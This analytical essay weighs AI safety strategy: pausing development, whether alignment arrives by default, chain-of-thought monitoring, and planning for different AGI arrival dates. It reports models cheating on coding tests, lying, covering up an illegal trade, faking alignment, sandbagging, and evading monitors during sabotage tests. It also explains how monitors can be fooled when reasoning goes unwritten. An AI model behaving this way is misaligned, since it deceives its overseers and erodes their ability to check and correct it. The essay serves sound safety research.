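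Bostrom's fuller models also account for how quickly safety research progresses and how much people prefer benefits that come sooner. Under many combinations of assumptions, the best policy in these models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. Häggström finds the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65.

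A pause at the last moment would let researchers study the system they were worried about. But it would depend on several companies stopping just when they were closest to success, which Soares told his imaginary researcher not to expect. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

His analysis also leaves out future generations. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned to examine the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's survival, but left it out to keep the piece short. Anyone who gives much weight to people not yet born would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

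The number of lives lost by waiting may also be lower than these figures, because existing AI could still save lives during a halt at the frontier. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current systems could drive years of innovation and growth as companies learn to use them and build more data centres.

### Would anyone use the time well?

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes researchers could now learn a lot from them.

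Anthropic's delay gives some idea of what a company does with a few extra weeks. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This helps because a pause wouldn't bind someone who stole a model. But more people could have done the same work without a delay.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company also reported a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts research on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which research counts. Embedded evaluators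 could examine those decisions, but the public would depend on how much the company let them publish.

A long halt would give researchers the time they lack for theoretical work that has to be done in sequence, but someone would have to fund and staff that slow work for decades. MIRI, which is calling for such a halt, has largely moved from this research to policy.

Researchers would also spend the halt studying models not much more capable than today's. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once the field has been solving alignment problems for years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want a single, internationally monitored project to cautiously take AI development further. Some of the evidence that the methods work could come only from that project, after the halt had begun to lift.

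## How far can we rely on AI turning out safe by accident?

Humanity could still avoid a catastrophe even if research finishes late, laws lack force and governments refuse to slow down, because the first AI capable of irreversible harm might never try to cause it. The commenter who set out the deadline argument thought there was a good chance of this, but considered betting on it insane.

### Luck, product training and muddling through

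People who expect alignment "by default" may mean quite different things, just as a town can stay dry in a flood for different reasons. The town may stand on high ground. Its builders may have raised the floors to keep out damp, which also kept out the flood. Or the residents may have piled up sandbags, rather badly, and enough of them held.

High ground is accidental safety at its purest. Something about the way AI systems learn makes them safe, although nobody intended it.

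AI companies train models to be honest and follow instructions because customers want that, and the habits may carry over to far more dangerous situations. The training is deliberate, but if it also prevented a catastrophe, for reasons nobody understood beforehand, that would still be largely luck. It works best on faults that customers notice, such as deleting someone's files. Customers would have no reason to complain about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power.

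In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field working on the problem hardly grows and discovers nothing surprising. He expects people to still take imperfect precautions. They might train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, or try hard to provoke bad behaviour before releasing a model. He compares people in this position to someone sleeping under a bednet full of holes, who won't necessarily get malaria.

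He prefers to call his approach a playbook rather than a plan, because "plan" suggests that people fail unless several things all go right. The playbook covers alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and computer security. He thinks partial success with any of these would help, even if the others went badly.

Karnofsky also lists the main objections to his hopeful picture. AI may quickly become far more capable than its supervisors. It may be hard to build human-level AI that has no ambitious goals of its own. And a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He considers each objection less than 50% likely to be right, but the chance that at least one is right is higher. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, the chance that all three are wrong would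 be only 22%, which fits his "more than 10%" but is far from safe.

It makes sense to count Karnofsky's precautions as plans and leave them out of any estimate of the chance that AI turns out safe by luck, because people have to take them before the danger arrives. Including them in that estimate as well would count them twice.

### Why AI might be safe without a plan

Today's language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. To do this well, a model has to learn a lot about what people want and what they think is wrong. Later training may then only have to steer it towards values it already understands. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) therefore suggests that current AI "might be unusually safe". It contrasts current AI with a system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as *StarCraft*, which would have had much less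 reason to learn what people care about.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* points out that GPT-4 could already say, in words people can read, whether an outcome was good or bad. It argues that later models could do this well enough to serve as a definition of human values. This weakens an old worry that people could never explain human values to a machine precisely enough. But the paper concedes that an AI could know what people value without caring about it.

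Karnofsky thinks a model might also come to care about what its supervisors want without much extra effort. A model that has learned human concepts can represent both "do what my supervisor hopes I'll do" and "fool my supervisor into thinking I did". If supervisors do even basic checks, fooling them may be hard for a system of roughly human ability, so training would tend to favour honest behaviour.

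He was writing about models with a lot of this early training and very little reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. He guessed that developers would use more reinforcement learning and that this would make things worse. They did use more, and Jan Leike describes some of the results in *Alignment is not solved*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike nevertheless wrote in January 2026 that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Two months later, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judged that models had become more aligned as they grew more capable, though too slowly to match the rising stakes. So Karnofsky's fear has not simply come true, but some of the credit may belong to people who noticed the faults and worked on them, rather than to luck.

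*Alignment will happen by default*, written by the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso in late 2025, makes the boldest version of the optimistic case. He finds current models "really nice and somewhat naive", and thinks most of their apparent misbehaviour comes from guessing wrongly what people want. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader receives an illegal tip while its colleagues press it for profits. It makes the trade and then covers it up, but when its instructions strongly discourage this, it almost never misbehaves. In another experiment, training a model against a lie detector that read its internal state cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

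Garriga-Alonso's best evidence is that models write out much of their reasoning and, he says, nobody has ever caught one scheming to take over the world.

All this applies to systems like today's, and dangerous AI is more likely to resemble them if it arrives soon. Accidental safety may therefore be more likely on short timelines. Dangerous AI that arrives in 2045 might be built in a different way, perhaps without using human text. Even so, Forethought thinks the risk of takeover is probably lower if AI comes later, because society would have spent more on safety and learned more by then, and because progress would probably be slower once AI automated AI research.

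### Are current models good evidence?

Garriga-Alonso invited people to attack his argument, and one reader replied that models lied to him every day. The reader had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it invented some. When he insisted on real ones, it invented more.

Other readers thought this was an honest mistake. Invented quotations will look like what the user asked for, just as an invented weather report will look like a weather report. Whether it was a mistake or a lie matters because mistakes should become rarer as models improve, while lies may only become more convincing. The first reader answered that the model must have known it couldn't read the document and had hidden that from him.

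He may be wrong about what the model knew, but it looked helpful without being helpful, and training can easily reward that by accident. Another reader cited Anthropic's own test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time despite instructions to say if a task was impossible. So clear instructions don't always work as well as they did on the stock trader.

A deeper objection compared AI systems to chess programs, which don't steer towards good endgames until they can tell which endgames are good. Similarly, an AI system might not seek power until it became capable enough for power to be useful, even if its goals never changed. Garriga-Alonso replied that a chess program that could talk would talk constantly about winning, so people would know its goal. That is a good answer as long as AI systems think in words and those words accurately reflect their goals.

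He has since added a note to the post calling one of its claims naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods, starts from almost the same observations and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he calls most current models "pretty well aligned". But he thinks researchers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, because people can still understand what a model did by reading a record of it, and misbehavior is usually noticeable.

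He expects later models to hide misalignment better. His reason is that a language model can play many characters, and training strengthens whichever one scores well. A weak model may do best by imitating a robot from fiction, and if that character is misaligned, it behaves like a film villain, with blackmail and threats. A very capable model can imitate a superintelligence convincingly, so training may favour that character instead, and a convincing misaligned superintelligence wouldn't make threats that got it caught.

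Hubinger worries most about training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward gathering money and influence, and enough training on them might produce a system that pursues its own goals over years and pretends to be aligned so that nobody changes those goals. Developers haven't done much of this training yet, so the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence about what it would produce.

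In early 2024, Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic and the misaligned characters a 10–15% chance. He now gives a 1–5% chance that early training on text would produce a misaligned system on its own, down from 5–10%. He doesn't combine the figures, but they imply rough limits. The total risk would be 20–25% if the three dangers overlapped completely and 31–45% if they never overlapped. The chance of escaping all three is therefore between 55% and 80%. This estimate leaves out the difficulty of supervising systems smarter than people, which he treats separately, and two of the three figures are nearly three years old.

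More experiments may not settle the argument soon. Researchers often study misalignment by creating it on purpose in small test cases, which Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares to the fruit flies that biologists breed. These experiments can show how easily misalignment appears and whether a treatment works, but not how often it would appear in a much more capable system that nobody had tampered with.

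### Reasoning that people can read

Garriga-Alonso's reply about the talking chess program relies on a second piece of luck. Current models do much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, called a *chain of thought*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who wrote the short-timeline plan described earlier, says "we got very lucky" that so much of this reasoning is visible. One reader of his plan thought that readable, honest reasoning, together with monitoring, would very likely stop the first AI that speeds up alignment research from scheming successfully.

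*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include staff of rival AI companies, gives the fullest account of this opportunity. It describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Such monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before acting.

A model may think aloud out of habit, which is useful but unreliable because the model could stop. It may also think aloud because it has to, which is a stronger reason to expect it to continue. This necessity comes from the Transformer design that today's models use. To produce each word, a Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers in one direction. It can carry a late result back to the early layers only by writing it down and reading it again. A long chain of reasoning therefore has to go through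 the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

If the worst acts require long reasoning, a monitor has a good chance of detecting them in advance. But the written reasoning might include only a harmless-looking part and leave out the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues say that a clean record isn't strong evidence of safety.

They also thought the readability might not last. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers however a model reaches them, so the model's reasoning could drift away from readable English. A company that penalises suspicious reasoning may teach a model to hide it. Even training a model's final answers to look good could affect its reasoning, because the same network produces both. Developers could also adopt a new design that reasons without words.

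*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking two properties of a model's written reasoning that could get worse. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the steps someone would need to reach the same answer.

For a while the measurements were reassuring. OpenAI tested whether models could deliberately control their written reasoning, and the models almost always failed. gentic.news' *OpenAI's new safety metric reveals AI models struggle to control their own* links the finding to GPT-5.4 Thinking and reports that OpenAI's researchers found it encouraging, since a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor.

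OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. Astra's model card calls the loss of monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

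By OpenAI's other measures, Astra is better aligned than Sol. It more reliably stays within what people have authorised it to do. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often.

The two findings are hard to interpret together. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80% of the cases, giving 80 flags, while Astra gets 40 flags. If the monitors still catch 80%, Astra misbehaved only 50 times, half as often as Sol. If they now catch only 40%, Astra misbehaved 100 times and nothing has improved. Monitors look at a model's actions as well as its reasoning, so their catch rate probably hasn't fallen that far. But a good score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when people can see less of the model's reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post reviewing OpenAI's safety claims, similarly questions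 whether some of Astra's better behaviour is good news or a warning sign.

OpenAI reports that Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers had told it to, and that there was no sign of secret messages in its reasoning. The company thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because Astra can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve, without writing anything down, maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, an order of magnitude beyond Sol. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitoring would be reliable on fewer tasks as models became able to do more unwritten reasoning. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, says he is "deeply worried" by the trend.

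Astra's design may have helped make its reasoning harder to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can run information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a word. This loosens the restriction that made models write out their reasoning. OpenAI attributes little or none of the lost readability to this design, though the post reviewing its claims expresses doubt about that. The experts who spoke to Fortune were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

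OpenAI says keeping reasoning readable is a core aim of its research. If so, this lucky readability began to decline while the company was trying to preserve it.

People could still deliberately preserve some of the safety that AI has by accident. Daniel Kokotajlo has urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest that companies measure readability, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if readability falls during training. None of this needs a scientific discovery, so it could be done quickly. But a company that gives up a more efficient design has to trust its rivals to do the same.

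The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, are also evidence against relying on ordinary product training, because the models had all received it. The incidents are weaker evidence about whether a model would try to do irreversible harm, since there is no sign that these agents were trying to.

### What is a plan worth if AI will probably be safe anyway?

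Let q be the chance that AI turns out safe without a plan, and r the readiness probability. Let e be a plan's effectiveness, meaning the chance that it prevents a catastrophe if it is ready in time and luck has failed. Then

chance of a good outcome = q + (1 − q) × r × e

The plan makes a difference only if AI would not turn out safe by accident, so r and e apply only to 1 − q. The table uses the 33% readiness from the worked example and assumes the plan works half the time.

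| Chance of accidental safety (q) | Good outcome without the plan | Good outcome with the plan | Gain from the plan | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 25% | 14.9 points | 75% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 58% | 8.3 points | 42% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 96% | 0.8 points | 4% |

The plan removes 16.5% of the risk in every row, so the gain is smaller when q is high and there is less risk to remove. Someone who believes q is 0.95 might reasonably decide to work on another problem where they can do more good.

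That doesn't make the remaining 4% acceptable. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 4% risk would mean an average of about 330 million deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. Even the plan's small gain would save about 66 million lives on average. That is slightly more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year, and few other projects could save as many.

Nobody knows q. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.5 should use the average, about 0.73, as long as r and e are the same in both cases. The optimistic guess therefore does little to offset the pessimistic one.

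The assumption that a plan works half the time is probably too generous for cases where luck fails, which are the ones where a plan matters. In those cases alignment has presumably turned out to be hard, and a plan is less likely to work on a hard problem. If e is only 0.2 in those cases and q is 0.7, the plan raises the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points instead of five. Monitoring is especially vulnerable because it depends on some of the same luck. If models learned to reason without words, Garriga-Alonso's main evidence of safety and the monitors' main source of information would both disappear.

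The formula can also illustrate Forethought's point about early arrival. In the worked example, the research had a 19% chance of being ready if dangerous AI came in five years and a 71% chance if it came in 20. Suppose that q is 0.8 in the early case, because the AI resembles today's models, and 0.6 in the late case, because it doesn't. With e at 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is about 82% in the early case and 74% in the late one. A drop in q from 0.8 to about 0.72 would be enough to cancel out the benefit of the extra fifteen years of research.

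These values of q are invented, and Forethought's other reasons for expecting a later arrival to be safer could easily outweigh the difference. A long delay is also less likely to lose any accidental safety if nobody uses the time to replace today's type of AI. A worldwide ban on research into new designs, which Scher and colleagues propose for other reasons, would help prevent that replacement.

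### Being lucky more than once

So far q has been the chance that AI as a whole turns out safe. But developers will build more than one dangerous system, and each of them may need to turn out safe by luck. If ten systems each have an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is only about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require each system to have about a 99.5% chance of being safe.

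Ten isn't many. Several companies each train new models every year, and smaller developers will eventually catch up.

The 60% figure assumes the chances are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. The leading companies train similar networks on much the same human writing, and they copy one another's methods. If all the risk were shared, so that the systems were either all safe or all unsafe, the chance that all ten are safe would be 95%. If about half of each system's risk were shared and the other half were independent, the chance would be about 75%.

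Shared risk also means that each success is evidence about the next system. If nine systems have turned out safe, the common approach is probably sound, and the tenth deserves more confidence than the first did. This reasoning works for ten similar systems, but it is weaker if each is more capable than the last, because greater capability, Hubinger argues, changes which characters training will favour.

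An AI system that is safe by accident may also stop being safe as it keeps learning. In a post for the safety organisation Redwood Research, Westover, Khandelwal and a co-author imagine agents whose goals gradually drift while developers keep correcting them. The developers can correct only the drift they detect, so hidden misalignment becomes more common over time, much as antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them. Better detectors would slow this down, but the authors think detectors alone can't stop it. If they are right, a system that was safe at release may not be safe two years later, and checking it again with the same detector wouldn't reveal the change.

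Whether independent risks are better than shared ones depends on how well safe systems can help contain an unsafe one. If a single unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe, independent risks are worse, because there are more chances for something to go wrong. But Karnofsky hopes that safe systems will greatly outnumber unsafe ones and help people contain them. If ten systems are each 95% likely to be safe and their risks are independent, the chance that half or more are unsafe is less than one in ten thousand. If the risk is entirely shared, there is a 5% chance that all ten are unsafe.

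Many companies use AI to monitor AI, and the monitor is often a closely related model with much of the same training as the system it watches. Companies could somewhat reduce the risk that both have the same hidden fault by using a monitor that someone else built in a different way, though this would be less convenient.

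## Should plans assume early or late arrival?

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two plans. The first is a measure such as better monitoring inside AI companies, which takes effect after 3 years and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The second is a scientific programme that takes 12 years and cuts the risk by 40 percentage points. The funder uses the arrival dates from the earlier worked example and, for simplicity, assumes that either plan is certain to work if it is ready before dangerous AI arrives.

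| Arrival date | Probability | Measure cuts the risk by | Programme cuts the risk by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 years | 30% | 10 points | 0 points |
| 10 years | 30% | 10 points | 0 points |
| 20 years | 20% | 10 points | 40 points |
| Average over all dates | | 8 points | 8 points |

The last two columns show each plan's leverage at each date. The measure helps in 80% of cases and the programme in 20%, but the programme helps four times as much when it does, so the two have the same expected benefit.

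A small change in the funder's probabilities breaks the tie. If the funder moves five percentage points from the 20-year case to the 10-year case, the programme is worth 6 points and the measure is still worth 8. If the five percentage points move from the 2-year case to the 20-year case instead, the programme is worth 10 points and the measure 8.5.

The programme is better than the measure whenever the chance that AI takes more than 12 years to arrive is over a quarter of the chance that it takes more than 3. Toby Ord's forecast puts those chances at about 50% and 90%, which makes the programme worth 20 points and the measure 9. If the funder instead gives the four dates probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the programme is worth 4 points and the measure 6. Two people who agree about what each plan would do can therefore choose differently because their forecasts differ.

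### Do dates matter for alignment research?

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth argues that arrival dates should hardly affect what alignment researchers work on. He estimates that, at any given time, researchers would need about 18 months to build their best idea for making AI safe, run basic tests and deploy it. He thinks six months is more realistic, but the 18-month estimate allows for overruns.

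Wentworth argues that if AGI is more than 18 months away, nobody has to start deploying the best current idea yet, so researchers should try to understand the problem better and find a better idea, whether they have 10 years or 100. His advice doesn't require them all to do theory, because experiments may be the best way to improve their understanding.

He sets a longer threshold, about five years, for decisions about training. A brilliant student may need three to five years of study before contributing anything important, while an experienced researcher can contribute now but may have little room to improve. If AGI is more than five years away, he would invest heavily in the student.

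When a reader asked where the 18 months came from, Wentworth replied that a competently run software project takes longer only if the engineers run into an unsolved research problem. That may be true of writing the software. But a company also has to adopt it, and according to the short-timeline plan, some security measures will probably take more than 18 months.

With ten years left, Wentworth's rule favours foundational research, which seems to be bad advice for the funder because the scientific programme would finish two years too late. Wentworth answers that good foundational work usually solves a problem holding up many approaches, so some of the benefit comes early. If the programme cut the risk by 10 points after four years and by the other 30 after twelve, it would be worth 14 points instead of 8. He is sceptical of theoretical work that is useful only once it is complete. A commenter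 thinks such work can still be worthwhile, citing research on what it means for something to be an agent.

The same commenter points out that people can shorten the 18 months. If AGI is close, engineers could start fitting the best current idea into companies' models today. If AGI is decades away, that work would probably be wasted, because researchers would have found a better idea by then.

Many ideas also need an intermediate amount of time. The commenter compares this to developing self-driving cars. A company that needs an impressive demonstration soon will use special road markings and detailed maps, while one with more time can train a system to drive anywhere. Advice to look for better ideas is therefore incomplete, because which ideas are worth developing depends on how much time is available.

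Another reader, Daniel Paleka, replied that the arrival date is closely linked to the kind of AI. Methods for interpreting a Transformer's internals may be very useful if dangerous AI arrives within ten years, but might fail completely on whatever has replaced the Transformer if it arrives in thirty. Wentworth agreed that this matters a lot, but thought forecasters should study the design directly, because the design affects the date and not the other way round.

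The date can affect the design of AGI too. Adam Jermyn gave an extreme example, in which humanity permanently loses the ability to make computer chips. AGI would then take longer, and researchers would have time to invent more efficient designs. Studying the design directly also carries a risk that studying dates mostly avoids, because working out which design will lead to AGI would help AI companies build it.

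Wentworth's thresholds looked distant in 2022, when he noted that most forecasters were very confident AGI wouldn't take off within 18 months. Eighteen months from December 2026 is mid-2028, which is after the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher. Under Wentworth's rule, anyone who accepts that forecast should be putting the best current idea into practice now, while anyone who accepts the expert panel's date of 2050 should be working on foundations. The rule now leads to opposite conclusions depending on which forecast one believes, although Wentworth wanted to show that dates hardly matter.

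### Probability and leverage

A planner choosing which arrival date to prepare for has to consider how likely each date is and how much their effort would achieve if that date proved right. In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare only how much effort would achieve, using three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

People usually argue that leverage is highest if AI arrives early, because the risk is higher in that case and few people are preparing for it. A commenter on *Broad timelines* adds that people can plan more concretely for a world that still looks like today's. The commenter also expects work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI comes later, and thinks work aimed at a later date would less often be useful if AI came early. People in AI safety may also have more influence now, since many of them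 work at or with the leading companies, whereas by 2045 the leading project could be Chinese or run by a government.

If AI arrives later, people will have more money and knowledge. According to Taylor and MacAskill, the effective altruism community, to which many people working on AI risk belong, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it between two and six times as large, though it could also shrink or lose interest. Understanding should improve too, since researchers have only recently begun to analyse some dangers in depth, such as using AI to stage a coup. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to prepare, so each extra researcher might make less difference.

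Taylor and MacAskill then factor in how good the future would be if AI didn't take over, which they think others have neglected. For example, preventing a takeover does less good if a handful of people then seize control of the world. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them together. Each probability assumes that AI doesn't take over and that everything in the rows above it went well.

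| Chance that | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe does lasting harm | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They think and bargain well enough to reach a very good future | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
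| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI research is automated in 2035 as in 2027, and by MacAskill's, 1.54 times as much. MacAskill is much more pessimistic about both dates, but only the ratio affects the comparison. Both also rate 2045 below 2035, largely because they think China would be more likely to dominate by then and that a dominant China would be more likely to concentrate power in very few hands.

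These ratios show how much more someone would have to achieve in the early case to justify preparing for it. If a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case, they would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet that condition. They are less convinced that funders would. If AI arrives early, skilled people will be scarce, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in the time available. If it arrives later, funders could build up new organisations gradually and might eventually pay for large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders think more about dates around 2035. For people trying to improve the future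 in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively suggest 2045, because that work matters only if AI doesn't take over, and they think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late.

How likely each date is can easily outweigh these differences. To justify preparing for 2027, someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely would need to achieve about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case. If they think 2027 is twice as likely, about 0.65 to 0.77 times as much is enough.

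The November forecasts make the 2027 case look more likely than it did in January, but a researcher who begins now has only about a year to affect it. An expert who could strengthen a company's monitoring within months may have more reason than before to prepare for 2027, while someone who would first have to learn the field has less.

The authors put little trust in their numbers. They say that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have made early arrival look best for the future. They had expected later dates to look best, and changed their minds partly after considering China's growing influence. They care more about the general point that planners should ask how good the future would be, as well as how likely people are to keep control of it.

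That caution is justified. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two probabilities, which are also the hardest to estimate, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of the final one. If he had given it the same value for both dates, his ratio would fall from 1.54 to about 1.3. The note also seems to miscalculate Taylor's total for 2045. It gives 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, which would narrow the gap between 2035 and 2045. Anyone who cares only about preventing an AI takeover can ignore the ratios.

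One reader of the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, suspected that the AI safety community gives too little priority to later dates, perhaps because of social bias. People who discuss the newest model every day may find it hard to take a date like 2045 seriously.

### Planning for the dates on which success is possible

Some people plan mainly for futures in which humanity survives. They reason that nothing they do will help if AI arrives very soon, so they may as well assume it arrives later. One such planner gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within 20 years but plans around a date roughly 30 years away, because success would probably require gaining extra time first.

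This is partly right, because a planner can ignore any arrival date for which all the available options do equally well or badly. In the funder's choice, neither plan helps if AI arrives in two years, so ignoring that case doesn't affect the comparison.

Planning for the dates on which success is *likely* is a mistake, though. Suppose that, without either plan, the chance of a good outcome is 10% if AI arrives in 2 years, 20% in 5, 40% in 10 and 70% in 20. The 20-year case then accounts for 41% of all good outcomes, although its probability is only 20%. A funder who weighted each arrival date by its share of good outcomes would value the programme at about 16 points and the measure at about 9, even though both are still worth 8.

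The calculation goes wrong because it gives the most weight to cases that would probably turn out well anyway. Leverage already measures what matters, which is how much difference the plan makes in each case.

Assuming success can also lead people to overlook the most important work. If humanity gets 30 years only because governments agree to slow down, somebody has to bring about that agreement. A researcher who assumes the 30 years and spends them on theory is relying on other people to do this, and if everyone does the same, there will be no agreement.

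These assumptions are especially dangerous in combination. Someone might plan for a future in which AI arrives late, alignment is fairly easy and governments cooperate. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance of being true, that future has a one in eight chance of happening.

Planning only for the most likely date is no better. In March 2026, Ord calculated from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast that AI as good as top human experts had a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, a 35% chance in the next one and a 37% chance after that. A planner who picked the next term as the most likely term would have ignored a 65% chance that such AI would arrive earlier or later.

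### What if the deadline turns out to be false?

Assuming an early date isn't always safer, because preparing too soon can do more harm than preparing too late. In the funder's case, picking the measure loses 30 points if AI arrives in 20 years, while picking the programme loses only the measure's 10 points if AI arrives in 5 or 10 years.

People who believe in a false deadline may abandon good research. A team might drop a project because it wouldn't reach its full effect until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one. The faster project is likely to be worse, since otherwise the team would probably have chosen it already. The team also loses any useful results the original project would have produced in its first year or two.

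Assuming early arrival also deters people from lengthy training. Some people rule out a PhD because AI may arrive before they finish, although doctoral students can do useful research and organise other students long before graduating.

Ord nearly made this mistake himself when he hesitated to write his first book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, because he thought AGI might be too close. He went ahead, and many people now working on these risks tell him the book inspired them. Afterwards, he decided there wasn't time for another, but in *Broad timelines* he says he overestimated the strength of that argument. He also describes meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field Ord had never heard of, called AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners. These are success stories, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects work, but a strict three-year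 deadline would have ruled out both.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Wiblin, Ord says a five-year project might lose between 20% and 50% of its expected value because AI could arrive first. A project that loses half is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good as the quick alternative. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival. He thinks people give too much weight to how much they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of their work pointless, since their decision could still have been right.

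People can also treat a near deadline as a reason to race. The argument is that if dangerous AI is coming soon whatever anyone does, responsible people should build it first. A commenter on Wentworth's post thinks the founders of OpenAI reasoned roughly like this.

The commenter was warning against deploying an idea based on the date alone. Someone might predict AGI in five years, allow 18 months to deploy the best idea, and start deploying it after three and a half years just because that date has arrived. It would be better to write down what evidence the prediction depends on, and to switch to deployment only if that evidence appears.

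Government policies that assume early arrival can also backfire if AI arrives late. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which may protect the US lead for a few years but also gives China a strong reason to make its own chips. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its chip industry. He says the White House considered this danger when drafting the restrictions, but was focused on shorter timelines.

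Finally, people who announce a deadline may lose credibility when it passes. Ord worries about this for *AI 2027*, which many news outlets reported as a firm prediction, although it was meant to illustrate how events might go. A co-author explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, and that by the time he changed his mind, the draft was nearly finished and would have taken a lot of work to rewrite. After the November forecasts, the title may yet look less embarrassing than Ord feared, but a range would still have been safer. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

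### Work that keeps its value across dates

Some work is useful almost whenever dangerous AI arrives. Better computer security, reliable incident reporting and officials who understand AI would help whether it arrives in 2028 or 2045. Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach aims to make technical safety work similarly useful across arrival dates.

The value of other work depends heavily on when dangerous AI arrives. Forethought thinks detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if it arrives soon. Nine years ago there were no large language models, and the technology could change just as much in the next nine. Teaching school pupils about the risk, supporting politicians at the start of their careers and building up AI safety research in China all take years to pay off, so they are worth more if dangerous AI comes later. Contacts at today's leading AI companies may lose their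 value if other companies take the lead.

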